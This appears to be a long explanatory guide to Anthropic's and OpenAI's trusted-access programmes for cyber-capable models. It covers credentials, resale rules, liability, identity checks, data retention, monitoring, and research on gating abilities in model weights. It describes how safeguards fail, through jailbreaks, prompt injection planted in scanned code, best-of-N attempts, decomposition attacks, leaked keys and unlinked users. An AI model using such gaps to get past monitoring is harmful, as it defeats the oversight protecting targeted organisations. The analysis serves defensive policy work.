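A thief who takes over the script's server can request new statements from the identity provider whenever he likes, just as the script does, without copying anything. A thief who finds a permanent cloud password that can produce such statements can do the same. Anthropic warns about this second case and notes that the method is only as secure as the identity provider. Anthropic now also has to trust the hospital's cloud to identify software correctly.

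Mistakes in the setup can also undo much of the benefit. An administrator might write the rule so broadly that it admits every script in the hospital's cloud account. Or the script's settings might still include the old API key, in which case Anthropic's library uses the key and ignores federation. The script works either way, so the team may not notice. Anthropic therefore tells customers to check which credential the software is using, remove the old key everywhere, and then delete it.

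### What the credential opens

The hospital's credential switches on Blue, which loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, the same model everyone else uses.

A credential can also give access to a separate model, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which SiliconANGLE describes as a custom version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a credential is worth more to a thief because GPT-5.6-Cyber rarely refused requests in OpenAI's test.

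In both cases the ordinary model may still be able to write an exploit, and only its training to refuse and the filters around it prevent it from doing so. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past these safeguards (a jailbreak) doesn't need a credential. Researchers have therefore tried to put sensitive abilities into a separate part of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and to switch that part off for ordinary users.

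*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology modules always learn from it, but the main network learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, the main network always learns, and a randomly chosen set of modules occasionally runs alongside it so that it learns to work with and without them. Much of the virology-specific knowledge ends up in the virology modules, which a developer could then switch on for an approved laboratory and off for everyone else.

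An alternative to GRAM is data filtering, where a developer trains a separate model for each group of users and leaves the forbidden subjects out of its training text. Filtering is reliable, but five models cost five times as much to train as one. Roland and colleagues scored each model on a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on that subject equally well, so a score of 1 matches the ordinary model. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and filtering averaged 0.96. On one of the switched-off topics, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65.

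They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text plus small collections about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering. It did much better than filtering when only half the training text had subject labels, which is probably closer to what a developer would face. Switched-off subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower is better), because filtering misses sensitive text that has no label. With four sets of modules, a single training run provides 16 combinations, and switching on several sets at once didn't make the model worse.

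The researchers also simulated an attacker trying to restore a missing subject by training the model further on about half a million tokens (word fragments) of text about it. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than a method that tries to erase a subject after training. The researchers expect an attacker with much more text or computing power to recover part of the missing subject.

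Much of the 0.60 score probably comes from a general command of language, which helps to predict text on any subject, so it doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of virology. The gap between kept and missing subjects grew as the researchers went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is a good sign for larger models. But they didn't test models as large as the leading ones, or the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

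I would expect cybersecurity to be harder to isolate than virology.

The cybersecurity modules learned from research papers, while the main network learned from general programming code. A model that reads code well can probably find flaws in it even with those modules off. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate abilities that overlap substantially.

GRAM makes jailbreaks less useful, but it doesn't protect against leaked credentials. Anyone who holds the laboratory's credential can use the laboratory's modules. But as long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can turn the modules off again by canceling the credential.

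### A key that nobody can cancel

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, want to control access to models that anyone can download. Their Tiered Language Models have one set of public weights and a secret key. The key is a list of swaps between small components of different layers, which move about 5% of the model's numbers to new positions without changing any of them. The public model has only general abilities, while the rearranged model also has the restricted ones.

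Swapping parts of a finished model would normally break it, so the researchers train both arrangements together from the start. The movable parts learn only through the secret arrangement, so that the public arrangement depends on them as little as possible. The researchers then train the movable parts on the restricted material, with a penalty for any change in the public arrangement's behaviour.

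The tests used models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, and harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. The larger model learned Spanish with the key, but its Spanish did not improve in the public arrangement. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Recall stayed near zero until an attacker had more than 90% of the swaps that make up the key.

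In another attack, the researchers trained the public arrangement on half of the biographies to see whether this would recover the other half. It recovered none of them, even after 100 passes through the text. This is good evidence that the key protects isolated facts, but a skill might be easier to recover, because a model can learn something about writing new exploits from working examples, while it can't infer one invented person's salary from another's. El Feghali and colleagues ran their attacks only on the biographies and offer no mathematical proof of security.

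The key is also very small. It takes up about 13 kilobytes for the 650-million-parameter model and would take up about 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. El Feghali and colleagues count the small size as an advantage because a developer can easily send the key to authorised users, but those users can just as easily forward it by email.

If that happens, the developer can't revoke the key. A developer can revoke an API key because every request goes to its server, which can start rejecting the key. But the thief has the downloaded weights on his own computer and can use the key to rearrange them without contacting a server. The developer can't see him do it, limit how much he uses the model, or change his copy. The key itself wouldn't show who leaked it either, because the swaps are part of the model's training and everyone with the same level of access has the same list.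 The developer could train and release a new model with a new key, but the old key would still work with the old weights.

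## May a downstream developer pass trusted access on to its customers?

By default, a downstream developer may not pass trusted access on to its customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both approve an organisation for internal use only. A security firm with trusted access may look for flaws in its own scanning tool, but it needs a second approval before it can use that access to serve a hospital that buys the tool. Both companies give this second approval only for services and products that give the customer no direct access to the model.

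Ordinary access is much less restricted. Under OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, any API customer could build a model into an application and offer it to end users. For Daybreak, however, OpenAI rules out "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for outside customers. (Proxying means relaying other people's requests through one's own account, and embedding means building the access into a product.) Anthropic treats serving customers without explicit approval as a violation of its terms and can remove a firm from the programme for it. Removal would presumably also end the firm's internal access.

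### Where internal use ends

Anthropic counts an organisation's work on its own systems as internal use. It also counts bug bounty research and privately reporting flaws to whoever can fix them, provided the organisation does this independently and not for a client. A security firm that tests a bank's website under the bank's public bounty scheme is therefore doing internal work, but the same test is external if the bank hires the firm to run it.

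OpenAI sets two conditions. The customer must own or operate the system, or have explicit permission to test it. The work must also be internal, which OpenAI's onboarding guide limits to "your own authorized team's work", excluding "externally offered security services". A letter from the hospital authorising a test would meet the first condition but not the second. The guide doesn't mention bug bounties.

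Customers are probably treated differently because a company that misuses a model on its own servers mostly hurts itself. If it serves customers, anyone who pays its subscription fee can use a model with relaxed safeguards, even though the model developer has vetted none of them.

A company can do both internal and customer-facing work if it keeps them separate. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* required companies to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. OpenAI now accepts a separate project. Anthropic accepts a separate workspace, except on its Team plan, where a company must keep customer work out of the organisation. This separation prevents accidents, but it can't show where a request started. If a consultant pastes a client's code into an internal project, the request looks like any other internal request.

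Approved companies have described their approval differently. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated zones, states that its approval from Anthropic covers only work on its own code and systems and isn't an endorsement of its product. NopSec, another security vendor, wrote in August 2026 that joining the programme let its platform, which runs on Claude through Amazon's cloud, bypass default blocks on legitimate dual-use work. Anthropic's current rules, issued in October, would require a separate approval if customers use that platform. However, NopSec's announcement came before those rules, and the company may have had permission for its product.

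### What Anthropic lets a company sell

Anthropic sorts external use into three types:

| Type | What the customer gets | Status in early December 2026 | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the company's staff have produced with Claude and reviewed. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output | Open | How the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive |
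| Constrained product | A defensive security product. The customer uses it but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention on | What the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it |
| Unconstrained product | Any other product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model | Closed | Nothing yet |

A company can apply only after Anthropic has approved it for internal use, and each service or product needs its own application. The company names a security contact and an officer who signs off. It can't edit or withdraw the form after sending it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. In October, applicants for managed services also had to confirm six security commitments.

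In a managed service, the vendor's staff run the model and read the results, whereas a customer such as a hospital can run a constrained product without their involvement. Anthropic's October rules counted a scanner as a product even if customers could only start it or change its settings.

Anthropic has opened these routes gradually. In August it invited companies to register interest through its *Build on Claude Mythos 5* form. By early October it was accepting applications for managed services but not for products, and it has since opened applications for constrained products.

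The data rules also affect the customer. A company with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention can apply it to internal use but not to a constrained product. The hospital therefore has to accept that Anthropic may keep the code the hospital submits to the scanner and the flaws Claude finds there, even though the hospital's contract is with the scanner's vendor and the information would be valuable to an attacker.

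### What OpenAI lets its partners sell

OpenAI selects partners for external use and doesn't take general applications. When the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program began in June 2026, partners could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber in their products and services but had to keep direct access to the model for themselves, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. OpenAI announced an expansion in August in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The partners included consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, the testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps, and security vendors such as Cisco and Cloudflare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reported that the program had become the Daybreak Defense Network by September.

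OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways a partner can work. In a product integration, the partner puts approved capabilities into "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. These are close to Anthropic's constrained product and managed service. Darktrace, a network security company, plans product integrations with constrained inputs and bounded outputs. Its customers won't be able to use the model as a general-purpose cyber assistant (Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program*).

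To join, a company fills in OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* form, describing its customers' need and its proposed use. If OpenAI likes the idea, it contacts the company, and OpenAI engineers help build and test the product. OpenAI publishes no entry criteria or target time for a decision, and submitting the form doesn't guarantee a place or access to a model.

Anthropic's route is much more predictable for a small firm. The advantage of OpenAI's route is that OpenAI's engineers work on the product and may notice, for example, that a supposedly fixed output includes a free-text box. A form that takes a week to review would be less likely to reveal this.

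OpenAI's partners may also get more capable access. Anthropic restricts constrained products to Defense Access, but OpenAI's partners can use Blue or Red, depending on the work. Cisco, for instance, is trying both tiers in scanners that inspect add-ons for AI agents. OpenAI chooses safeguards to suit the work, which may include identity checks, agreed limits on what to test, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

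### Checking the product instead of the customer

In August, Anthropic explained why it considers these products safer. The riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards something harmful. The risk is much lower when the user can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert.

Both programmes seem to follow the rule that the less a customer can direct the model or see its raw output, the less the model developer needs to know about the customer, though neither company puts it quite this way. An analyst at the hospital with direct access could ask the model for anything, so Anthropic has to decide whether it trusts her. If she can only press a button that returns patches, Anthropic can review that feature once and let the vendor sell it to many hospitals. Neither company has published a requirement that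 those hospitals verify their identity with it, although OpenAI lists identity checks among its possible safeguards.

This works only if customers can't direct the model, which is hard to guarantee. A code scanner has to read whatever the customer submits, so a criminal could add a comment to the code telling the model to put a working exploit in its explanation of the flaw, a trick called prompt injection. Returning only a line number and a severity rating would prevent this, because neither has room for an exploit. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task, but its announcement doesn't explain how they work.

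Even if the trick fails and the product does exactly what its maker intended, its findings could still help an attacker. A report on an unpatched server shows where the server is weak. A patch can reveal this too, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

The attacker would still need an exploit, but he could get one elsewhere. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, which all started from a known flaw, the open-weight models rarely refused and often succeeded. So a criminal could take a confirmed finding from a constrained scanner and ask an open-weight model to write the exploit. Neither the scanner's vendor nor the developer of the scanner's model would see that request.

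It is debatable how much the scanner contributes to such an attack. Anyone can now use Claude Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, so the criminal could get a list of possible flaws without the scanner. The relaxed safeguards mainly help the scanner confirm which flaws are real. This saves an attacker time on false alarms, but a model that writes exploits on request would help the attacker much more.

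Anthropic's early rules for Project Glasswing limited members' ability to share what Claude Mythos Preview had found. In May, Anthropic revised its position so that members could warn others who might have similar flaws (Reuters, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). Lawmakers and others had argued that the limits could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage (Quartz, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no organisation should face contractual limits on warning others about urgent risks.

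The disagreement is strongest over flaws in widely used software. A report on faulty code that the hospital wrote itself mainly endangers the hospital, but a report on a flaw in a component that ten thousand organisations run could help someone attack any of them. Each of those organisations also has a good reason to want a copy.

### Who checks that the customer owns the target?

Whether a finding does harm often depends on who ordered the scan. The same list of unpatched flaws that helps a hospital secure its systems would help a criminal attack them. Removing the prompt box from a product doesn't stop a criminal from ordering a scan, because he can still choose a target without prompting the model.

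Under the published rules, the downstream developer seems to be mostly responsible for checking ownership. Anthropic asks applicants who uses their product and how, but it doesn't list any specific proof that customers must give. OpenAI's partners work with each customer to define the boundaries of an engagement.

Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, shows how difficult the check can be. To join the research preview, when the product was called Claude Code Security, a company had to promise Anthropic that it would scan only code it owned and had the rights to scan. This could include open-source projects it maintained or actively contributed to, but not code it licensed from others. Someone on its security team also had to approve the use. These terms restricted honest customers too. The hospital probably licenses its appointment software from a supplier, so it couldn't have scanned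 one of the systems it most needs to protect.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the product also checks that the user's connected account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, belongs to the GitHub organisation that installed the scanner. This is decent evidence that the user can access the code, but not that the user owns it, because anyone can set up a GitHub organisation and copy somebody else's code into it. Copying open-source code this way is legal, and a thief could do the same with stolen code.

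A scanner that tests live websites can ask customers for better evidence that they control a site, such as a particular file placed on it. Outsiders usually can't place that file unless they have already broken into the site, in which case they have less need of the scanner.

In a managed service, a person can check what the customer is asking for. A tester who receives a list of addresses can look up who owns them, call the owner, and refuse the job if the contract doesn't match. This may be a better reason to allow managed services than the fact that customers don't see raw output. But the check works only if the tester is careful, and a busy firm with a paying client has some incentive not to look too closely.

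### Three companies, two sets of rules

If the hospital hires a four-person firm to try to break into its network, and the firm wants Claude to write exploits, the firm needs Red Team Access and then approval for a managed service. The hospital doesn't have to apply for anything. The firm's testers run the model, check the results and deliver a report.

Some parts of that report are harder to classify. Testers commonly include instructions for reproducing each flaw, and sometimes a script. Anthropic's October examples of finished deliverables were a findings report and patched code. A script that a tester has reviewed might also qualify, or it might count as raw model output. The firm would have a weaker case if the hospital's analyst emailed questions and a tester pasted them into Claude and returned the answers, because the analyst would then be prompting the model through the tester.

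OpenAI requires the same firm to have a place in its partner programme, even if the hospital has authorised every step of the test. NCC Group and SpecterOps already have places, but a four-person firm has to fill in the interest form with no guarantee of getting one.

The hospital might try to get around this by getting approved itself and giving the testers accounts. But Anthropic wants the testing firm itself to apply. OpenAI's August contract addendum limited access to the customer's "own personnel" and prohibited sharing credentials with third parties. The addendum didn't define "personnel", so an individual contractor might qualify, but a separate company that sells testing probably wouldn't.

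A second company sells a scanner by subscription. The hospital connects its code and receives a list of confirmed flaws with suggested patches each morning. This looks like a constrained product under Anthropic's rules, so the company can apply now. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real. If the scanner proves each flaw by writing a full exploit and breaking into a test copy, it probably needs Red Team Access, which Anthropic doesn't yet offer for products.

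The company also has to work out what counts as raw output. The term can't cover everything the model writes, because Anthropic gives suggested patches as an example of acceptable output, and the model writes those too. It presumably means the model's full response, including whatever it adds around the patch. If the scanner displayed that response unedited in an "explanation" panel, the product might no longer be constrained.

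OpenAI could approve the scanner as a product integration, perhaps with the stronger tier. One partner, Sophos, uses OpenAI's cyber models in its Managed Risk service to verify how an attacker could exploit a flaw and to cite evidence for each verdict. The service also guides fixes that analysts review. The subscription company might therefore be able to build a more capable scanner with OpenAI than with Anthropic, but only if OpenAI accepts it as a partner.

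The third company makes a coding assistant with a chat box, where customers can type anything and see the answers. Anthropic considers this an unconstrained product, which it doesn't currently approve for any company. OpenAI prohibits embedding Daybreak in a product outside the partner programme, and a general chat box isn't the kind of bounded workflow it describes for partners.

The company could limit trusted access to a "check for flaws" button that returns findings, and keep the ordinary safeguards on the chat box. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Security. The scan runs on a Mythos model, but a user who starts working on a patch interactively gets only the models their organisation already has. A user could copy a finding into the chat box and ask for an exploit, but the usual refusals would apply.

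Alternatively, the customers could get approval themselves. For example, enterprise customers of the coding assistant Cursor can apply to Anthropic's programme (Tech Dev Notes, *Cyber Safeguards*, 2026), so Cursor's maker doesn't have to pass on its own approval.

### Who pays when access reaches the wrong person?

A company that applies to Anthropic for external use must accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic's help page names the addendum but doesn't include its text, so a prospective applicant can't learn from the page who would pay if one of the applicant's customers misused the product.

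In August 2026, the Telugu version of OpenAI's application form, whose title translates as "Request trusted access for cyber", included the full contract in English. OpenAI has since renamed the form "Request Daybreak Access" and may have changed the terms, so the terms below are from the August version.

The contract defines "Approved Access Credentials" as the organisation's ID, the API keys and the individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer may make access available only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. It may not give the credentials to third parties, and it may not share or sell the capabilities behind them without OpenAI's written consent. Without the ban on sharing capabilities, a company could keep its key secret and still relay outsiders' requests through its own server. OpenAI could presumably give written consent for a partner's product.

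The customer is responsible for everything that happens with its credentials. If a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, the customer must cover what OpenAI has to pay, including legal costs, as in OpenAI's biology contract. The main services agreement's limits on the customer's liability don't apply to the addendum.

Suppose an employee of the testing firm lends his login to a friend, who uses GPT-5.6-Cyber to break into a clinic. The clinic sues OpenAI and wins $2 million. The firm would owe OpenAI the $2 million plus OpenAI's legal costs, even if the main agreement limited the firm's liability to the $50,000 it had paid that year. If a thief had stolen the login, the firm might owe the same amount, because the clause covers any use that violates the terms and doesn't specify who the user must be. A court might read the clause more narrowly.

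Such claims are probably rare. The clinic would have to discover that the attacker had used an OpenAI model, and the best evidence would be in OpenAI's own records. The threat of liability also affects large and small firms differently. A large consultancy has a lot to lose from unlimited liability and can afford lawyers and security staff. A four-person firm can't pay $2 million whatever it has signed, so beyond a certain point a larger liability doesn't make it more careful, though it might deter an honest small firm from applying.

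Customers with government work face further limits. The August contract had a separate version for government missions, under which contractors and security vendors could use the access only to support the mission that OpenAI had approved. It excluded ordinary corporate security, commercial product development and resale, so a contractor that defended a government network couldn't use the same access to defend a hospital.

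The customer must also keep its application up to date. If a consultancy said it would test only its own systems and then started working for clients, failing to tell OpenAI would be a material breach, a violation serious enough that the other side can usually end the contract.

Finally, the customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used its credentials without authorisation or for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI needs this information to cut off a stolen key, but the customer has reasons to hesitate. Reporting may reveal the customer's own breach, and OpenAI can suspend the customer's access without a refund. If the customer replaces the key without telling OpenAI, it violates the duty to report, but OpenAI may never find out. The August terms included no leniency for a customer who came forward early.

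## Who can check a user who arrives through a cloud or another company's product?

The model developer can verify such a user if the user applies to it directly. Otherwise it has to trust the cloud provider or company in between. Monitoring what the user does afterwards is harder, because the prompts may stay with a cloud host, and under some contracts nobody stores them.

Suppose an analyst at the hospital uses a patching tool. The tool's maker buys access to the model from a reseller, which gets it through a cloud host such as Amazon. The reseller is a platform, meaning a service through which other people or companies reach the model. A coding assistant with its own user accounts is also a platform. The hospital's administrator decides which staff can log in to the tool. In a chain like this, each party can typically see the following, although contracts and settings can change it:

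| Party | Legal identity | Login | Prompts | Outputs | Payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Only of those it has verified | Only for its own accounts | Its software screens them; what its staff can see depends on the cloud | Same as prompts | Only from those who pay it directly | What an applicant declares |
| Cloud host | Of the company that holds the cloud account | For the cloud account | If it runs the model service itself | Same as prompts | The cloud bill | Rarely |
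| Platform | Of its direct customers, if it asks | For its own accounts | Yes, because it relays them | Yes | From its direct customers | If it asks |
| Downstream developer | Of the hospital, but seldom of the analyst | For the tool | Yes | Yes | The hospital's subscription | What the contract states |
| Customer's administrator | Of the staff, as their employer | For the staff | Only if the tool provides logs | Same as prompts | The hospital's own bills | The analyst's job |

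If the analyst used the tool to attack a supplier, the hospital could name her but probably couldn't tell what she had asked for. The tool's maker could read her requests but might know her only by an email address. The model developer's filters might flag the text without identifying the hospital it came from. Someone would have to combine these records, and each company would first need a reason to look.

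The gap is much smaller when a person deals with the developer directly. An independent researcher with Defense Access on a Pro plan has shown an identity document to Anthropic's verification firm, and Anthropic keeps the researcher's prompts.

### Linking a cloud account to a verified customer

Many organisations access Claude through a cloud provider they already use. Their requests arrive with the cloud's credentials, so Anthropic needs to know which cloud accounts belong to customers it has approved. Anthropic has these organisations open an ordinary Anthropic account, link their cloud account to it, and apply for approval from there.

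On AWS, Amazon's cloud, the hospital's administrator enters the account's 12-digit number and creates a "verification role" inside the account, using a link or command from Anthropic's portal. The number alone would prove very little, since anyone who had seen it could enter it, but creating a role takes administrative rights. On Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, the administrator runs commands from the portal.

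A customer can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, and can add one after approval without applying again.

The link proves that the applicant controls the account, but not that the applicant owns it. Consultancies often administer their clients' cloud accounts, so an approved consultancy could probably link a client's account and pass the technical check, even though Anthropic's rules forbid it to serve clients without a separate approval.

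The link also doesn't show which people or programs use the account afterwards. Anthropic relies on the cloud's login system to identify them, and on the hospital to manage that system properly. For Red Team and Specialized Access, Claude Console shows an administrator how many seats the organisation has used. Anthropic's instructions for linked cloud accounts don't describe a similar counter, so the seat caps may be harder to enforce there.

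### Sending a platform's user to the developer

Somebody who uses Claude through a coding assistant may have no cloud account to link. Since the assistant's maker can't pass on its own approval, Anthropic lets the maker send its users to Anthropic for verification. Anthropic's *User Profiles* and the programme's instructions describe the process:

1. The platform registers its user with Anthropic and receives an ID for that user's profile.
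2. It requests an enrolment link for the profile and gives the link to the user.
3. The user opens the link, signs in with their own Anthropic account, confirms the connection, and applies like anyone else.
4. Anthropic decides. The profile then lists the user's cyber approval as pending, active or rejected.
5. The platform attaches the profile's ID to the requests it makes for that user.

The platform can add details such as the user's country, when they opened their account, and whether they are a business, but Anthropic doesn't verify these. The approval is more trustworthy because a platform can't simply declare one of its users approved. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* doesn't list approval among the fields a platform can fill in. The user also doesn't have to show the platform a passport.

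Anthropic still depends on the platform to attach the right ID to each request. If a fault or break-in caused the platform to attach the analyst's ID to a stranger's request, the request would appear to Anthropic to come from a verified user.

A user could also ask an honest friend to open the link and go through the checks. The user's platform login would then be approved on the basis of the friend's passport. Anthropic could look for this by comparing the applicant's email address with the scrambled version of the user's address that a platform may send, but its instructions don't mention this comparison. In October, Anthropic warned that enrolment links expire quickly, which at least makes an old forwarded link harder to use.

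If a platform resells Claude to other companies, each profile represents a company that buys it rather than a person. Anthropic can then verify the company without knowing which employee is using Claude. Anthropic offers only Defense Access and Red Team Access through platforms, so a team that needs Specialized Access to test power grids has to get it another way.

### Labels that tell users apart

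OpenAI asks API developers to label their users too, but the label doesn't show that a user has been approved. Developers put it in the `safety_identifier` field, which replaced the earlier `user` field, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI recommends the field for products in which individuals interact with a model, but doesn't require it.

The label should stay the same for each user, and the developer should make it by hashing the username or email address. A hash is a code calculated from a piece of text, and the same text always gives the same code. OpenAI can therefore see that 40 requests came from one user of the patching tool without learning the user's email address. If people can try the product without logging in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows the developer to send an ID for the visit instead.

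The main benefit of labelling each user is that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off everyone else. If suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold and the developer hasn't sent labels, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the whole organisation's access to the models concerned. If the developer has sent them, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. A developer with thousands of customers therefore has a good reason to send labels.

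OpenAI can also block a label completely, and it currently does this for risky biology and chemistry. It can't yet unblock a label. OpenAI tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. This is necessary because a user who signs up with a new email address gets a new label.

If OpenAI suspended users after 20 suspicious requests, a criminal with ten email addresses could make 19 from each, or 190 in total, without any label reaching the limit. OpenAI might still notice the organisation's total, but it would have trouble telling one criminal from ten curious customers. It could also mistake two people for one, since colleagues who share a login share a label.

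OpenAI cannot check the label against a person, because the developer made it and deliberately left out anything that would identify the user. Another intermediary can relay the label without adding a check. Vercel, which runs a gateway for sending requests to AI models, tells its customers to supply a hash or random ID for each user and to include no personal information.

How well the label identifies a user depends on the developer's own sign-up process. OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. If there is an investigation, a developer that checks ID cards can match the label to a name, while one that accepts any email address may find only a newly created email account.

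### When an organisation vouches for its own people

When the hospital's administrator adds a colleague to an approved workspace, Anthropic accepts the colleague on the administrator's word. The hospital employs the colleague, so it is in a good position to judge.

A software vendor knows much less about its customers' staff than an employer knows about its own. A model developer therefore has good reason to let an employer vouch for its own team but not to let a vendor vouch for everyone who buys a subscription.

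Employers can still be careless. Anthropic advises customers to treat trusted access like any other privileged access. Testers should get Red Team Access, other people who do security work should get Defense Access, and everyone else should have no trusted access. The administrator must also make sure each new person meets the tier's security requirements.

On some clouds, an administrator could vouch for many people without naming any of them. In October, an approval on Claude Platform on AWS applied to every workspace in a linked account. Anthropic now tells customers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. A hospital could do this by linking an AWS account that only its security team uses, so that its website developers don't get access by accident.

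### Why the choice of cloud matters

Amazon and Google each give customers two ways to use Claude. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Agent Platform are the cloud companies' own services for renting models. Claude Platform on AWS and Claude Platform on Google Cloud are Anthropic's service, which customers reach through their cloud accounts. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states which company processes the customer's data in each case, and this affects how the Cyber Verification Program works:

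| Route to Claude | Company that processes the data | Access to the programme in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS or Google Cloud | Anthropic | All tiers, after the customer links its account |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | All tiers, after the customer deploys a Claude model and links its subscription |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Google | All tiers, after the customer links its project, accepts a safety addendum and turns on data sharing with Anthropic |
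| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Only organisations with an exemption from data retention |

Bedrock is restricted because the programme requires by default that people can review what the automated safety systems flag, and Bedrock doesn't yet support this. Identity isn't the reason, since Anthropic can link a Bedrock customer's AWS account as well.

As a result, a bank with an exemption from data retention can join the programme through Bedrock, but a hospital willing to let Anthropic keep its prompts can't. The bank's exemption removes the retention requirement, which Bedrock can't meet even when a customer consents. The hospital could stay with Amazon by switching to Claude Platform on AWS, but its prompts would then go to Anthropic.

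On Google's service, the customer has to turn on data sharing. It accepts the addendum for each project, then names Anthropic as the recipient separately for each model and location. A hospital using two models in each of three locations would have to name Anthropic six times. Anthropic doesn't specify what data Google then shares, but it presumably includes at least the flagged prompts and outputs, because reviewers would need to read them.

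OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock through two models, `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol` for Blue and `openai.gpt-5.6-cyber` for Red. On OpenAI's own API, the tier is a separate setting from the model, but on Bedrock the choice of model also determines the tier.

This should suit a cloud host, which can allow or block an account's access to a particular model without understanding OpenAI's tiers. But both listed models belong to the GPT-5.6 generation, while direct customers can use Daybreak with newer ones. OpenAI doesn't explain on the same page how it links its approval to an AWS account, or whether its staff can review what a Bedrock customer does.

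### What monitoring misses without stored data

A developer that knows who the customer is may still have no record of what the customer asked. Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store prompts or outputs after answering a request. Its software can still examine each request as it arrives but can't look back at earlier ones.

Some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, 300 of them would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Software that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't detect this repetition.

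It also cannot connect the pieces of a decomposition attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but may together reveal an attempted attack.

Stolen credentials are a similar problem. If the hospital's script has checked patches every night and suddenly starts writing exploits, the change suggests that someone else is using its credential, but noticing the change requires a record of the earlier nights. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

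Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that conversations with its most capable models be kept for 30 days, whichever cloud the models run on. Its staff can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when automated systems flag one, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

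Thirty days is enough to catch a burst of 300 attempts, but an attacker who waited five weeks between steps would outlast it.

Many customers disliked the requirement anyway, especially in regulated industries. A hospital that uses Claude to investigate a break-in might have to submit files containing patients' details. A bank may have promised its own clients that no new supplier will store their information. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's rule with OpenAI's plan to offer businesses its most advanced models without retaining their data.

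### Leaving the records with the customer

Both companies now want automated systems to look for patterns in stored conversations without letting their own staff read them.

Anthropic's version is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends any warning to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic has to review it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to deal with the warnings.

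Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers and is introducing it in phases. Its API documentation already lists EFS among the available arrangements, although in early December the Cyber Verification Program's page still described general availability as upcoming. Customers who use EFS give up some features. For example, they can't submit new batches to Anthropic's batch processing service.

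OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August, which uses automated systems to look for patterns across related requests. The records stay on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. OpenAI now requires this system for any customer that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber in a project with zero data retention.

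The two designs would treat a dishonest employee differently. Under EFS, the warning about the hospital's analyst goes to the hospital, which knows who she is and can also read what she asked, as no party in the original chain could. The hospital could question her the same afternoon. OpenAI's system gives the hospital the same opportunity, but OpenAI could also suspend access itself.

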